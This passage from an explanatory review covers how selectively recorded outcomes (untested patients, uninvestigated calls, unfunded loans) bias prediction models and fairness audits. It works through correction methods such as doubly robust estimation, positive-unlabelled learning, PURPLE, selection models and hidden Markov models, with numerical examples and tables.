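The study used more than 30,000 calls, each with over 1,000 features, to predict whether someone would report the family again within six months. One model was trained on all calls and another only on calls that the county didn't investigate. The all-calls model looked better against the recorded outcomes, but the two looked equally good on uninvestigated calls alone. The doubly robust estimate, which covers all families, favoured the model trained on uninvestigated calls and showed that the all-calls model underestimated risk.

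Nobody knows what would have happened to the investigated families without an investigation, so Coston and colleagues also simulated 100,000 cases in which both outcomes were known. The doubly robust estimate came closest to the truth, while using the recorded outcomes made the worse model look better. For real families, they compared the models' scores with social workers' later decisions. If each model selected half of all calls for investigation, about the current rate, the model trained on uninvestigated calls would catch 73% of the cases in which social workers later removed a child from home, and the model trained on all calls would catch slightly more than half. This comparison is weaker evidence than the simulation because it treats social workers' judgement as the standard, so it can't show whether a model finds children they overlooked.

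Coston and colleagues acknowledge that the missing-at-random assumption can't be tested, but think it may be reasonable here because the data contain most of what call workers see. They suggest setting aside calls that workers almost always investigate, since workers don't need a score for those. The equivalent step in a hospital would be to set aside patients whom doctors almost never test, which would remove the neglected patients from the evaluation.

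Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, used outcome modelling to search for fairer models. Models with about the same overall accuracy can treat groups differently. Among the models whose average error is within a set limit, their algorithm finds the one with the smallest gap between groups, for example in average predicted risk.

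The researchers tested the approach on 7,414 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which funded 44.9% of them. People from disadvantaged regions made up 21.7% of applicants but 19.7% of those funded. So that every applicant had a known outcome, the researchers generated artificial funding decisions and defaults that followed patterns in the real data. Scoring the models only on funded applicants understated the gap between regions for every method they tried. It also overstated the AUC of models trained only on funded applicants. The artificial funding decisions depended only on recorded features, so labels were missing at random by construction. This may not hold for real loans, because loan officers may know things the database doesn't contain.

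They also audited COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting reoffending, with data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. The average COMPAS score was 0.194 higher for Black defendants than for White ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Among simple models whose training error was within 1% of COMPAS's, the gap ranged from −0.060 to 0.120. But the public data leave out defendants who stayed in jail, so they could not correct for selective labels and could compare accuracy only for the defendants in the data.

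### When the model decides whose results the hospital sees

Accuracy measured only among checked people can be too low as well as too high. In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) simulated 10,000 cases and a model with a true AUC of 0.84. The estimated AUC was 0.68 when they revealed outcomes mostly for cases that were hard to predict, and 0.91 when they revealed mostly easy ones. Weighting brought the estimate back to 0.84 both times.

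The researchers then made the chance of seeing an outcome depend on the outcome itself. AUC, sensitivity and specificity stayed correct, but the predicted risks no longer matched the observed frequencies. The share of flagged cases that were truly positive fell from 75% to 61% when negatives were more likely to be seen, and rose to 86% when positives were. Weighting corrected this too, but only because the researchers had set the probabilities themselves. A hospital can't estimate from its records how testing depends on outcomes it never saw.

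Using a model can also leave outcomes unrecorded. Corbin and colleagues trained three models on Stanford hospital records to predict the results of common blood tests for haematocrit, troponin and sodium. They simulated an alert that advises doctors not to order a test when the model is confident of the result. If doctors comply, the tests that remain in the data are mostly those with results that are hard to predict. The AUC on these tests was up to 20% below the true value, a large enough error that a hospital might discard a model that works.

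One remedy is to withhold a small random share of alerts, such as 5%, and give the test results from those cases a weight of 20. In the simulations, this recovered the true AUC, although the estimate became noisier as the share of withheld alerts shrank. The randomisation corrects for results that are missing because of the alert. All the data came from tests that doctors had already ordered, so they provide no information about patients for whom no doctor considered a test.

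*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) extends these methods to estimate how well a model will do at a new hospital where nobody has yet seen any outcomes. It weights each checked patient by the usual 1/*e*(*X*) multiplied by how much more common that kind of patient is at the new hospital than at the old one. In tests on eICU, a database of intensive-care records, the paper's doubly robust estimate tracked the true error more closely than methods that corrected only for the missing outcomes or only for the difference in patients between hospitals. The method needs the same two conditions as before, and also assumes that patients with the same features have the same risk at both hospitals. Ulichney and Coston note that overlap can be partly tested with the data, but the other two assumptions can't be tested directly.

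### What a table of accuracy by group can show

Developers often check fairness by calculating a model's accuracy separately for each group. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls it naive to calculate this from only the people whom past decisions accepted. Including everyone and counting untested people as negative doesn't solve the problem either.

The two groups from earlier each have 1,000 people, 200 of them sick, and doctors recorded half of the cases in one group and a quarter in the other. Suppose a model flags 80% of recorded positives and 20% of recorded negatives in both groups. Measured against the records, its error rates are the same for both. Now suppose doctors tend to miss patients with unusual symptoms, whose data resemble those of healthy people, so the model flags only 20% of the missed positives.

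| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded positives flagged | 80 of 100 | 40 of 50 |
| Recorded negatives flagged | 180 of 900 | 190 of 950 |
| Missed positives flagged | 20 of 100 | 30 of 150 |
| All sick people flagged | 100 of 200 | 70 of 200 |
| True sensitivity | 50% | 35% |
| True specificity | 80% | 80% |

A model's true sensitivity is the average of its sensitivity for recorded and unrecorded cases, weighted by the detection rate. For each kind of case, the model is equally sensitive in both groups, but the second group has more unrecorded cases, so the model misses 130 sick people in that group and 100 in the first.

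A model with equal true error rates in both groups can also appear to have unequal ones when it is scored against recorded labels. If doctors miss cases at random within each group and the model's true sensitivity and specificity are 80% in both, it will flag 27% of recorded negatives in the first group and 29% in the second. A developer who adjusted the model to close that gap would make its true error rates unequal.

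Coston, Mishler and colleagues demonstrated this kind of harm in simulated data where one group was more likely to get help that lowered its risk. They used a false-negative rate that counts a truly positive case with a score of 0.3 as 0.7 of a miss. Before any adjustment, the true rate was 0.50 in both groups. After a standard procedure equalised the error rates on recorded outcomes, it rose to 0.58 in the group that got more help and 0.64 in the group that got less. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) then proposed a procedure that aims to equalise the counterfactual error rates instead.

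Even with complete and accurate labels, unequal accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that a model is flawed. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that the best possible model will generally have different error rates in groups that differ in their features or in how common the disease is. Suppose patients with chest pain have a 50% risk and other patients a 10% risk, whatever their group, and the model flags everyone with chest pain. Its sensitivity will be 83% in a group where half the patients have chest pain and 36% in a group where a tenth do, even though it estimates everyone's risk correctly and treats patients with the same symptoms identically.

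Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend a weighted comparison alongside the usual table. In this example, they would reweight the whole population until chest pain was as common as in the group of interest, then compare the model's accuracy in the reweighted population with its accuracy in the group. The difference would vanish, which shows that symptoms explain it. They also applied the method to American census data, with groups defined by race and ethnicity. The recorded features explained much of the difference in accuracy for a model predicting who earns more than $50,000, but generally not for a model predicting who has public health insurance.

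However, a weighted comparison can miss a bad model, because a model that did not use chest pain and scored patients at random would also show no difference after reweighting. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* also notes that random errors in a group's labels raise the model's measured error for that group, even if it predicts the truth as well there as it does for other groups.

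Selective testing makes the comparison even less reliable. Pfohl and colleagues show that if the chance of appearing in the data depends only on recorded features or group, the best model for each group in the data remains correct for the whole population. If that chance depends on both the true outcome and the group, as it can under disparate censorship, the same score may mean different risks in different groups even when no such difference appears in the data. Trusting either the ordinary table or the weighted comparison then requires an explicit assumption about who got tested and why.

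## Statistical models that infer the missing positives

Weighting works only if a hospital knows whom its doctors checked and if labels are missing at random. A table of diagnosis codes often doesn't show who was tested, and doctors may have chosen whom to test based on signs that nobody wrote down. Another approach is to model how cases go missing, fit the model to the records, and use it to estimate how many people have the condition and who is likely to have it. The records alone can't determine these estimates, so every such model needs an assumption from outside them.

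### One detection rate for everybody

Machine learning researchers call data positive and unlabelled if a label of 1 means a confirmed positive and a label of 0 could mean a positive or a negative. *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease* (2025) notes that this description fits health records well.

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, formalised the simplest assumption, which is that the recorded cases are a random sample of all true cases. The recorded rate, as before, is the true risk multiplied by the detection rate. If every true case has the same chance *c* of entering the records, the detection rate is *c* whatever the patient's features, and so

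P(*Y* = 1 | *X*) = P(Ỹ = 1 | *X*) / *c*.

A developer can therefore train an ordinary model on the records, as if every 0 were a real negative, and divide its predictions by *c*. A developer who only wants to rank patients can skip the division, because it doesn't change their order.

The records don't determine *c*, for the same reason they don't determine prevalence, but they set a minimum. Nobody's risk can exceed 100%, so *c* can't be lower than the highest recorded rate among any kind of patient. If 40% of patients with a certain rash have a recorded diagnosis, *c* is at least 40%.

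Many methods assume that *c* equals this minimum, which amounts to assuming that some kind of patient is certain to be ill. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) lists several versions of this assumption. All of them attribute as many of the missing labels as possible to low detection rather than to the disease being rare. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (Shanmugam, Hou and Pierson, 2024) argues that this is unrealistic in medicine, where symptoms rarely prove that a patient has a condition. If only 80% of the patients with the rash have the disease, the true value of *c* is 50%, and a developer who uses 40% will overestimate the prevalence by a quarter.

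A single detection rate also fails to correct for differences in how often cases are recorded in each group. In the two-group example from earlier, doctors recorded 150 of the 400 cases, or 37.5%. Dividing the recorded rates of 10% and 5% by 37.5% gives 26.7% for the first group and 13.3% for the second. These figures add up to the right total of 400 cases, but illness still appears twice as common in the first group, when it is equally common in both.

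### Detection rates that depend on the patient

Whether a sick person sees a doctor depends on how bad the symptoms are and on the person's socioeconomic status, as Bekker and Davis (2018) point out in *Learning from positive and unlabeled data*. Bekker and colleagues therefore replace the constant *c* with a detection rate *c*(*X*) that varies with the patient's features:

P(Ỹ = 1 | *X*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *X*) × *c*(*X*).

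A developer who knows *c*(*X*) can correct for the missing positives by counting each recorded case as 1/*c*(*X*) true cases. In the second group, where doctors detect a quarter of cases, each recorded case counts as four positives, and the developer subtracts three negatives to keep the number of people the same. The 50 recorded cases become 200 positives and the 950 zeros become 800 negatives, which are the true counts. Bekker and colleagues proved that a model's error, calculated with these weights, is correct on average. Unlike the inverse-probability weights used for biopsies, these weights require no confirmed negatives.

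Usually nobody knows *c*(*X*), and if it can depend on the features in any way, the records provide almost no information about risk. A low recorded rate could mean low risk for one kind of patient and poor detection for another. Even the ranking of patients by risk, which the records determined when *c* was constant, is no longer identified.

Bekker and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring detection to depend on fewer features than the disease does. If detection depends only on whether a patient has insurance, a developer could split the records into insured and uninsured patients and treat the detection rate as constant within each group. To find the two rates, though, the developer would need each group to include a kind of patient who is certain to be ill.

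Splitting the data becomes impractical when detection depends on many features, so the researchers estimate risk and detection together, with a technique called expectation-maximization. It starts with a rough guess at each patient's risk *r* and detection rate *c*, and calculates the chance that a 0 is a missed positive:

P(*Y* = 1 | Ỹ = 0, *X*) = *r*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *rc*).

With a risk of 20% and a detection rate of 25%, the chance that a zero is a missed case is 15.8%, which matches the 150 missed cases among the second group's 950 zeros. The algorithm then uses these chances as weights to refit the risk and detection models, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. Chang and Wiens later adapted the technique to disparate censorship, where the data also record who was tested.

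Bekker and colleagues tested their method on eight public data sets, on subjects ranging from mushrooms to hospital readmissions, after hiding some of the positive labels. Detection rates ranged from 20% to 80%, depending on two or four yes-or-no features. The method ranked cases significantly better than two methods that assume a constant detection rate. It also did better than treating every 0 as a negative, which itself sometimes beat the constant-rate methods. A constant-rate method is meant to label the right number of cases as positive, but if those are the wrong cases, it adds false positives to the false negatives already in the data.

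The researchers had invented the features that controlled detection and told their method which ones they were. Hospitals have no such list, and a feature like income may affect both who falls ill and whose illness doctors notice. According to *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, existing methods must either estimate a detection rate for each case or make overly restrictive assumptions about how labels go missing.

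### Comparing groups without knowing either group's rate

A health agency deciding where to spend money may not need to know how common a condition is, only how much more common it is in one group than in another. Shanmugam and colleagues designed a method called PURPLE to estimate this ratio. It assumes that every recorded case is real, that all true cases within a group have the same chance *c*<sub>*A*</sub> of being recorded, and that people with the same features have the same risk whatever their group. The recorded rate is then

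P(Ỹ = 1 | *X*, *A*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *X*) × *c*<sub>*A*</sub>.

Suppose we want to compare how common partner violence is in two groups of women who visit an emergency department, and the only feature we have is whether a woman has a facial injury.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a facial injury | 10% | 30% |
| True risk with an injury | 40% | 40% |
| True risk without one | 10% | 10% |
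| Detection rate | 50% | 25% |
| Recorded rate with an injury | 20% | 10% |
| Recorded rate without one | 5% | 2.5% |
| True prevalence | 13% | 19% |
| Recorded prevalence | 6.5% | 4.75% |

The records wrongly show violence as more common in the first group. But in both groups, the recorded rate is four times as high for women with a facial injury as for women without one. Since detection doesn't depend on the injury, the true risk must also be four times as high. If we call the risk without an injury one unit, the average risk is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 units in the first group and 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.9 units in the second. Violence is therefore 1.9/1.3 ≈ 1.46 times as common in the second group, which is correct.

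We never found out how big a unit is. Risks of 20% and 5% with detection rates of 100% and 50% would produce the same records, and so would risks of 80% and 20% with detection rates of 25% and 12.5%. In general, multiplying every risk by a constant and dividing both detection rates by it leaves the records unchanged. The constant cancels when we divide one group's average risk by the other's:

P(*Y* = 1 | *A* = *a*) / P(*Y* = 1 | *A* = *b*) = (average of P(*Y* = 1 | *X*) in group *a*) / (average of P(*Y* = 1 | *X*) in group *b*).

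The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that people with the same features have the same risk, whichever group they belong to. PURPLE can find a difference in prevalence only if the groups differ in their features, because it attributes any other gap in recorded rates to detection. Suppose the second group's risk were 1.5 times the first group's for the same injuries. The true prevalence ratio would be 2.19, but PURPLE would still estimate 1.46.

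Shanmugam and colleagues proved that an error of this kind makes the estimate too low, as long as the group with the higher prevalence also has the higher risk at the same symptoms, by a constant factor. Even when this condition holds, PURPLE can identify the wrong group as worse affected, contrary to their conclusion that policymakers can be confident when it finds a group to be worse affected. For example, if the first group's risk were twice the second group's for the same injuries, the true prevalence would be 26% in the first group and 19% in the second, but PURPLE would still estimate that violence is 1.46 times as common in the second group.

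The researchers recommend checking whether a model without PURPLE's restrictions fits the diagnoses better, and whether PURPLE's predicted diagnosis rates match the recorded ones in each group. These checks can expose some false assumptions, but neither can detect a constant difference in risk between groups, because the model can fit the records equally well by changing its estimated detection rates.

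### Partner violence in emergency departments

By one estimate, health records capture only about a quarter of intimate partner violence cases. Shanmugam and colleagues first tested PURPLE on real hospital records, simulating which patients had a condition and which cases went unrecorded. PURPLE's estimates stayed close to the true ratio, while some earlier methods gave ratios more than four times too high. The simulated condition depended only on a patient's symptoms, so PURPLE's key assumption held by design.

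They then applied the method to adult women in two sets of American emergency department records, one from a Boston hospital with 293,297 visits and one from a national sample with about 15 million. The features were the diagnosis codes from each visit, and the recorded positives were visits with a code for partner violence.

| Group | Compared with | Estimated ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Medicaid patients, national | All other patients | 2.44 |
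| Medicaid patients, Boston | Medicare patients | 2.65 |
| Legally unmarried patients, Boston | All other patients | 1.48 |
| White patients, national | Non-White patients | 0.82 |
| Poorest quarter of postcodes, national | All other patients | 1.16 |
| Richest quarter of postcodes, national | All other patients | 0.87 |

Medicaid is public insurance for people with low incomes, and Medicare mainly covers people over 65. The second Medicaid figure does not clearly replicate the first, because the Boston data included insurance status only for patients in these two programmes, so the second figure largely compares younger women with older ones. Shanmugam and colleagues acknowledge that the risk of partner violence for a given set of symptoms depends on age, which violates the method's main assumption.

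The income result is the best argument for making the correction. Recorded diagnoses showed no consistent trend with income, whereas the corrected estimates fell as income rose, in line with earlier research on partner violence. This suggests that doctors are less likely to diagnose partner violence in poorer women. The evidence is indirect, since nobody knew which women in the data had experienced violence. The neglect that left labels missing may also have affected the features. If staff record poorer women's injuries less thoroughly, PURPLE will underestimate their risk.

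An earlier version of the work, Shanmugam and Pierson (2021), *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, includes a more direct check using more than 400,000 comments from news sites. A comment was labelled toxic if most of its annotators thought it was. Among comments without that label, the 10% that the model scored highest had been called toxic by more annotators than the rest had. So the model was picking out toxic comments that the majority vote had missed, at least in the judgment of a minority of annotators.

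### What a decision to test reveals

Suppose two patients have identical records that suggest little risk, and a doctor tests only one of them. The doctor probably noticed something about that patient that isn't in the file. The economist James Heckman published a model in the 1970s that uses this kind of reasoning to correct for selection. It has one equation for the test and one for the outcome:

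*T* = 1 if *Xβ*<sub>*T*</sub> + *u* > 0

*Y* = *Xβ*<sub>*Y*</sub> + *Z*.

Here *Y* is a measurement such as a blood level, *u* stands for unrecorded reasons for a test, and *Z* for unrecorded influences on the outcome. The model assumes that *u* and *Z* follow a joint normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, in which *u* has a variance of 1 and its covariance with *Z* is *ρ*. Among tested people, the average outcome is then

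E(*Y* | *X*, *T* = 1) = *Xβ*<sub>*Y*</sub> + *ρλ*(*X*),

where *λ*(*X*) is the average of *u* among tested people with those features. If doctors test 90% of such people, *λ* is about 0.2, because it takes little to get a test. If they test only 10%, it is about 1.75. So if patients from rarely tested groups turn out to have higher blood levels than their records would suggest, *ρ* is positive, and untested people must have lower levels than tested people with the same records. The size of *ρ* determines how much lower.

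The same features influence both terms of the last equation, so only the exact shape of *λ*, which comes from assuming a bell curve, separates their direct effect on the outcome from their effect on who gets tested. *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2023) describes the model as only weakly identified without further constraints. Econometricians often look for a variable that changes a person's chance of being tested but not their risk. The paper instead uses two kinds of medical knowledge.

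In their model, each person has a risk score *r*, made up of recorded features and an unrecorded part *Z*. The chance of disease rises with *r*, and the chance of a test rises with

*αr* + *Xβ*<sub>Δ</sub>.

The number *α* measures how strongly doctors respond to risk. The coefficients *β*<sub>Δ</sub> capture everything else that makes a test more or less likely, such as a screening policy or discrimination. Heckman's model is the special case in which the outcome is *r* itself and *Z* follows a bell curve.

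The prevalence constraint fixes the share of the population that has the disease, using a figure from other research. Models that combine residents' complaints to a city with inspections also use information from outside the selective record. In the two-group example, if we knew that 20% of all 2,000 people are sick, we could work out that 250 of the 1,250 untested people have the disease, but not which group they belong to. If all 250 were in the second group, prevalence would be 10% in the first group and 30% in the second. If all were in the first group, it would be 35% in the first and 5% in the second.

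The expertise constraint assumes that doctors test mostly according to risk, so some features affect testing only through their effect on risk. Height, for example, should not influence whether a woman is tested for cancer unless it changes her chance of having cancer. Setting *β*<sub>Δ</sub> to zero for height makes *α* easier to estimate, because any link between height and testing must then come from doctors' response to risk.

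Balachandar and colleagues proved, for Heckman's special case, that adding either constraint does not on average make the other estimates less precise, and usually makes them more precise. In 200 artificial data sets with yes-or-no outcomes, both constraints also generally brought the estimates closer to the truth. The researchers generated these data from the model itself, with true constraints, so the results show what the constraints contribute when they are correct.

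### Breast cancer in women whom nobody screened

Balachandar and colleagues tested their model on real data from 54,746 women aged 45 or younger in UK Biobank. Of these women, 51% had a mammogram in the ten years after joining, and 3% of the women tested were diagnosed with breast cancer. British screening starts at around 50, so younger women who have a mammogram tend to have a particular reason. The researchers set the overall prevalence at 2%, based on published cancer statistics. These figures imply that roughly 1% of the untested women had cancer, about a third of the rate among tested women.

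They applied the expertise constraint to features such as previous biopsies, but let age, genetic risk, race and socioeconomic features affect testing directly, so the model can detect when doctors test a racial group less than its risk warrants. The estimates for Black and Asian women suggested such undertesting, but these groups were so small that the results were also compatible with no difference.

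Some of the untested women came back for a follow-up visit after the ten years. Among them, 4.1% of those in the top fifth for predicted risk had a cancer diagnosis in the follow-up period, compared with 1.6% in the bottom fifth. Among tested women, the rates were 6.0% and 1.8%. The model's AUC was 0.63 in both groups, about the same as for established breast cancer risk scores.

This is stronger evidence than a fit to the original records, because the model was fitted without these later diagnoses. But it covers only untested women who returned, who may be healthier or more attentive to their health than those who did not. A later diagnosis also requires someone to look for the cancer. And the comparison tests whether the model ranks women correctly, so it can't confirm that 1% of the untested women had cancer during the first ten years.

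In another check, the researchers withheld each woman's family history of breast cancer from the model. The model's estimates of the unrecorded part of each woman's risk partly recovered this information. Among women in the top fifth of these estimates, 15.6% had a family history of breast cancer, compared with 7.5% in the bottom fifth.

Without the prevalence constraint, the model estimated that cancer risk rises with age and then falls, which contradicts what is known about the disease. The tested women showed the same false trend because the youngest of them had been tested for unusual reasons and were at much higher risk than other women their age. The constraint prevented the model from estimating that a large share of young untested women had cancer, and the estimated risk then rose with age.

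The constraint is only as accurate as the figure it uses. Published cancer statistics include only diagnosed cancers, so if doctors overlook many cases, the figure will be too low. A single national figure also can't correct an error that affects one small group, because missed cases in that group barely change the total.

### Inferring missed cases from late diagnoses

Many diseases get worse while they go undiagnosed. If doctors test a group less often, more of its diagnoses will come at a late stage, so the stage at diagnosis can help estimate how many early cases doctors are missing. In *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026) use the stage at diagnosis to correct risk predictions.

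The method is a hidden Markov model, which describes a sequence of states that nobody observes directly. At each point in time, a person has no disease, early disease or late disease, and can only move forward. The records show a negative test, an early-stage or late-stage diagnosis, or no test. The chance of a test depends on the person's stage and, before late disease, also on their group. The model assumes that tests are always right, that early disease becomes late disease at the same rate in every group, and that late disease is so obvious that doctors detect it equally quickly in everyone.

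Suppose that in each six-month period, doctors find 10% of early cases in a well-monitored group and 5% in an underserved one, and that 10% of the cases they don't find progress to the late stage. If we follow everyone until diagnosis, 53% of cases in the first group will be diagnosed early, compared with 34% in the second. We can work backwards from these shares and the rate of progression to calculate the two detection rates, and then use those to calculate how many people are sick but not yet diagnosed.

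The model estimates the chance that a person would be diagnosed within a certain time if doctors tested that person as often as they test a well-monitored reference group. This is different from the chance that the person has the disease, because cases that doctors miss even in the reference group still count as negative. In the two-group example, a perfect version of this correction would raise the second group's rate from 5% to the first group's 10%, but the true rate in both is 20%.

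Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues use the fitted hidden Markov model to assign new labels. Everyone in the reference group keeps their original label, as does anyone in the underserved group who already has a diagnosis. For each undiagnosed person in the underserved group, they estimate the probability that the person would have been diagnosed if tested at the reference group's rate, then randomly assign a positive label with that probability. They then train an ordinary prediction model on the new labels.

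The measure of success was the observed-to-expected ratio, which is the number of diagnoses that occur divided by the number the model predicts. A ratio above 1 means the model underestimates risk. In 200 simulations of 50,000 patients each, a standard model had a ratio of 1.34 in the underserved group. Removing the group variable lowered the ratio only to 1.30. The corrected model had a ratio of 1.01 (1.02 in the paper's abstract). Its AUC was 0.70, the same as the standard model's, so the correction changed the level of predicted risk but not how well the model ranked patients within the group.

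These ratios come from a fair test, because the researchers scored every model on fresh simulated patients whom doctors tested at the reference rate. They also tried breaking the assumptions:

| Simulation | Standard model | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| All assumptions true | 1.34 | 1.01 |
| Tests miss 10% of early and 5% of late cases | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| Disease progresses faster in the underserved group | 1.28 | 0.90 |
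| Some people already have undiagnosed disease at the start | 1.25 | 1.01 |

Imperfect tests caused the most error. When the true early testing rate in the reference group was 10%, the model estimated 44% and removed less than half of the bias. Faster progression had the opposite effect, because it produces more late diagnoses even without extra delay, which the model counted as undertesting. In the example above, if 13% of the underserved group's undetected cases progressed in each period instead of 10%, only 29% of its diagnoses would be early. A model that assumed 10% would estimate a detection rate of 3.9% instead of the true 5% and add too many missed cases.

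### Kidney disease and a partly circular test

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues then applied the method to chronic kidney disease in 123,460 UK Biobank participants. Within five years, 3,524 were diagnosed, about four in five of them at a late stage. Early kidney disease has no symptoms, so the researchers assumed that doctors test people with early disease as often as people without the disease. Without this assumption, the fitting algorithm did not reach a stable answer.

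Testing differed far more by medical history than by social group. The odds of a urine test were about ten times higher for people with diabetes than for people without it. They were about 30% lower for women than for men, but higher for non-White participants and for people in the most deprived areas. The researchers suggest that the last two groups may have had other illnesses that the data did not capture. The study's reference group was the patients the researchers expected to be diagnosed fastest: White men from less deprived areas with diabetes, high blood pressure and cardiovascular disease.

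For people without diabetes, the observed-to-expected ratio was 1.55 for the standard model and 1.01 for the corrected one. The "observed" diagnoses in these ratios include ones that the hidden Markov model had imputed, so the ratios can't be interpreted in the same way as the similar simulation result. The corrected model was trained on labels imputed in the same way. It used logistic regression, whose average prediction matches the average training label, both overall and within any group coded as a yes-or-no feature. Diabetes was one of those features, so the corrected model's ratio would have been close to 1 even if the imputed labels were wrong. The 1.55 mainly reflects how many diagnoses the hidden Markov model added, which was about 55% of the number in the records.

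Earlier studies give the result some support. They are in line with the model's estimates that kidney disease takes about four years to progress from an early to a late stage, and that doctors had diagnosed 58% of cases by the end of the five years. A direct test would require kidney tests on a sample of people whom doctors had not tested.

### When a neglected group's disease looks different

Shanmugam and colleagues left men out of their study of partner violence because the symptoms in men are less well understood, and the same injuries might not imply the same risk as in women. All these models share this problem, since doctors may neglect a group because its illness doesn't match what they have learned to look for.

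Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, 200 of whom have a heart condition. In the first group, the condition always causes chest pain. In the second, three quarters of patients have only tiredness, and doctors don't recognise the condition in them. In each group, doctors find half of the cases with chest pain.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People with chest pain | 400 | 100 |
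| Sick people with chest pain | 200 | 50 |
| Sick people without chest pain | 0 | 150 |
| Recorded cases | 100 | 25 |

A developer who uses a single detection rate of 50% would double the recorded cases and conclude that the second group has 50 sick people instead of 200. Letting the detection rate vary with symptoms doesn't help, because a recorded case can stand only for missed cases with similar symptoms, and every recorded case involved chest pain.

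PURPLE would estimate that the condition is a quarter as common in the second group as in the first, when it is equally common in both. In each group, the recorded rate is 25% among patients with chest pain and zero among those without it. The method would therefore infer that doctors detect the condition equally well in both groups, and that it is more common in the first group because more of its members have chest pain. The model would fit the records perfectly and pass both of its checks.

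A selection model with a prevalence constraint would at least show that cases are missing. If 20% of all 2,000 people are known to be sick, there must be 275 cases beyond the 125 in the records. But nothing in the records connects these cases with tiredness in the second group, so the model's other assumptions determine where it places them. Balachandar and colleagues' version allows doctors to test one racial group less than another at every level of risk, but it has only one *α*, so it assumes that doctors respond equally strongly to signs of risk in every group. A separate prevalence figure for each group would show that 175 of the missing cases are in the second group, if the figures came from testing a sample of people rather than from counting diagnoses.

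The hidden Markov model relies on late disease being obvious in everyone. If doctors eventually recognise the disease in patients with tiredness once they become very ill, the data will include many late diagnoses and the model will correctly infer a delay. But if these patients die or leave the area before they are diagnosed, they will be counted in neither the early nor the late diagnoses. The second group's 50 patients with chest pain could then have the same mix of stages as the first group's patients, and the model would detect no delay to correct.

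## Experiments that hide known labels

Researchers can't check a correction against the true outcomes of people who were never tested, but they can recreate the problem in data with labels they trust. They change some of the positives to negatives by a rule they choose, train a model on the altered labels, and score it against the originals. This lets them measure how much harm the missing positives do and how much of it a correction undoes. Researchers tested the positive-unlabelled methods and the hidden Markov model described earlier in much this way.

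### When unequal testing makes a model worse for one group

Chang and colleagues simulated patients with ten features each and split them equally between two groups. A formula turned the features into a risk score, and everyone who scored 5 or more was sick. Simulated doctors tested everyone above their group's threshold and a small random share of the rest. As one group's threshold rose from 5 to 7, more of its sick patients went untested, starting with those who had the lowest scores, and their labels were hidden.

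The researchers then looked for gaps in how well a model ranked patients. One measure was the difference in AUC between the groups. The other used cross-group AUC, the probability that a random sick person from one group scores above a random healthy person from the other. Ideally, this probability is the same whichever group the sick person comes from.

If the two groups have the same mix of features and the same link between features and disease, the model can't distinguish them. Unequal testing therefore doesn't create a gap in performance between the groups, although the model may still be inaccurate for both.

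Suppose instead that people with the same features have the same risk, but one group is generally sicker. In the simulation, undertesting the sicker group widened both gaps, while undertesting the healthier group had little effect. The AUC gap stayed at or below 0.01 even when doctors missed nearly all of the healthier group's cases.

Chang and colleagues explain that undertesting the sicker group hides more positives because that group has most of them. Their proof suggests another reason, which is that undertesting the sicker group can stop the recorded rate from rising with risk. Say that everyone with a score of 6 or 7 is sick, and that the sicker group makes up 70% of people with a score of 6 and 90% of people with a score of 7. If doctors miss all of the healthier group's cases, the recorded rates are 70% and 90%, which still rise with the score. If doctors miss all of the sicker group's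 cases, the recorded rates are 30% and 10%, so people with the higher score look healthier.

Gaps also appeared when the disease depended on different features in each group, as the symptoms of a heart attack may differ between women and men. The gaps grew as this difference increased and as a larger share of the group went untested. A hospital can use standard statistical tests to check whether two groups differ in their features. It's much harder to find out whether the disease depends on those features differently, because each group's records are missing a different share of the positives.

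These results concern only ranking, and they rest on the strong assumptions that the features perfectly determine who is sick and that doctors apply a sharp threshold to the same kind of score that determines the disease. Chang and colleagues expect this to be partly true of real clinics but say it is unclear to what extent.

### Whether a model can tell the groups apart

Medical images are a more realistic test, since a model has to find both the disease and any trace of group membership in the pixels. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, used five collections of skin photographs, eye photographs and chest X-rays. They divided patients by sex, age, race or skin tone, for eleven combinations of data set and grouping. For each combination, they relabelled a random 25% of one group's positives as negative, trained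 ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals, and tested all of them on the original labels.

Separability, meaning how easily a model can tell the groups apart, was measured as the AUC of separate models trained to predict the group from the image. It ranged from 0.64 for sex in eye photographs to 0.99 for sex in one set of chest X-rays. Where separability was below 0.9, the damaged labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above 0.9, the group with hidden positives lost more accuracy as separability rose, while the other group was mostly unaffected.

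A short formula explains the pattern. A model that fits the damaged labels predicts

P(Ỹ = 1 | *X*) = Σ<sub>*a*</sub> P(Ỹ = 1 | *X*, *A* = *a*) × P(*A* = *a* | *X*),

which is the average of the groups' recorded rates, weighted by how likely the image is to come from each group. If the image reveals the group, one weight is 1 and the others are 0, so each group gets its own recorded rate. If the image reveals nothing about the group, everyone gets the same average.

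Suppose two groups are the same size, and patients in both have a 60% risk of disease when an X-ray shows a certain shadow. The hospital flags anyone whose predicted risk is above 50%.

| Second group's positives hidden | Groups distinguishable: first group | Groups distinguishable: second group | Groups indistinguishable: everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| A quarter | 60% | 45% | 52.5% |
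| Half | 60% | 30% | 45% |

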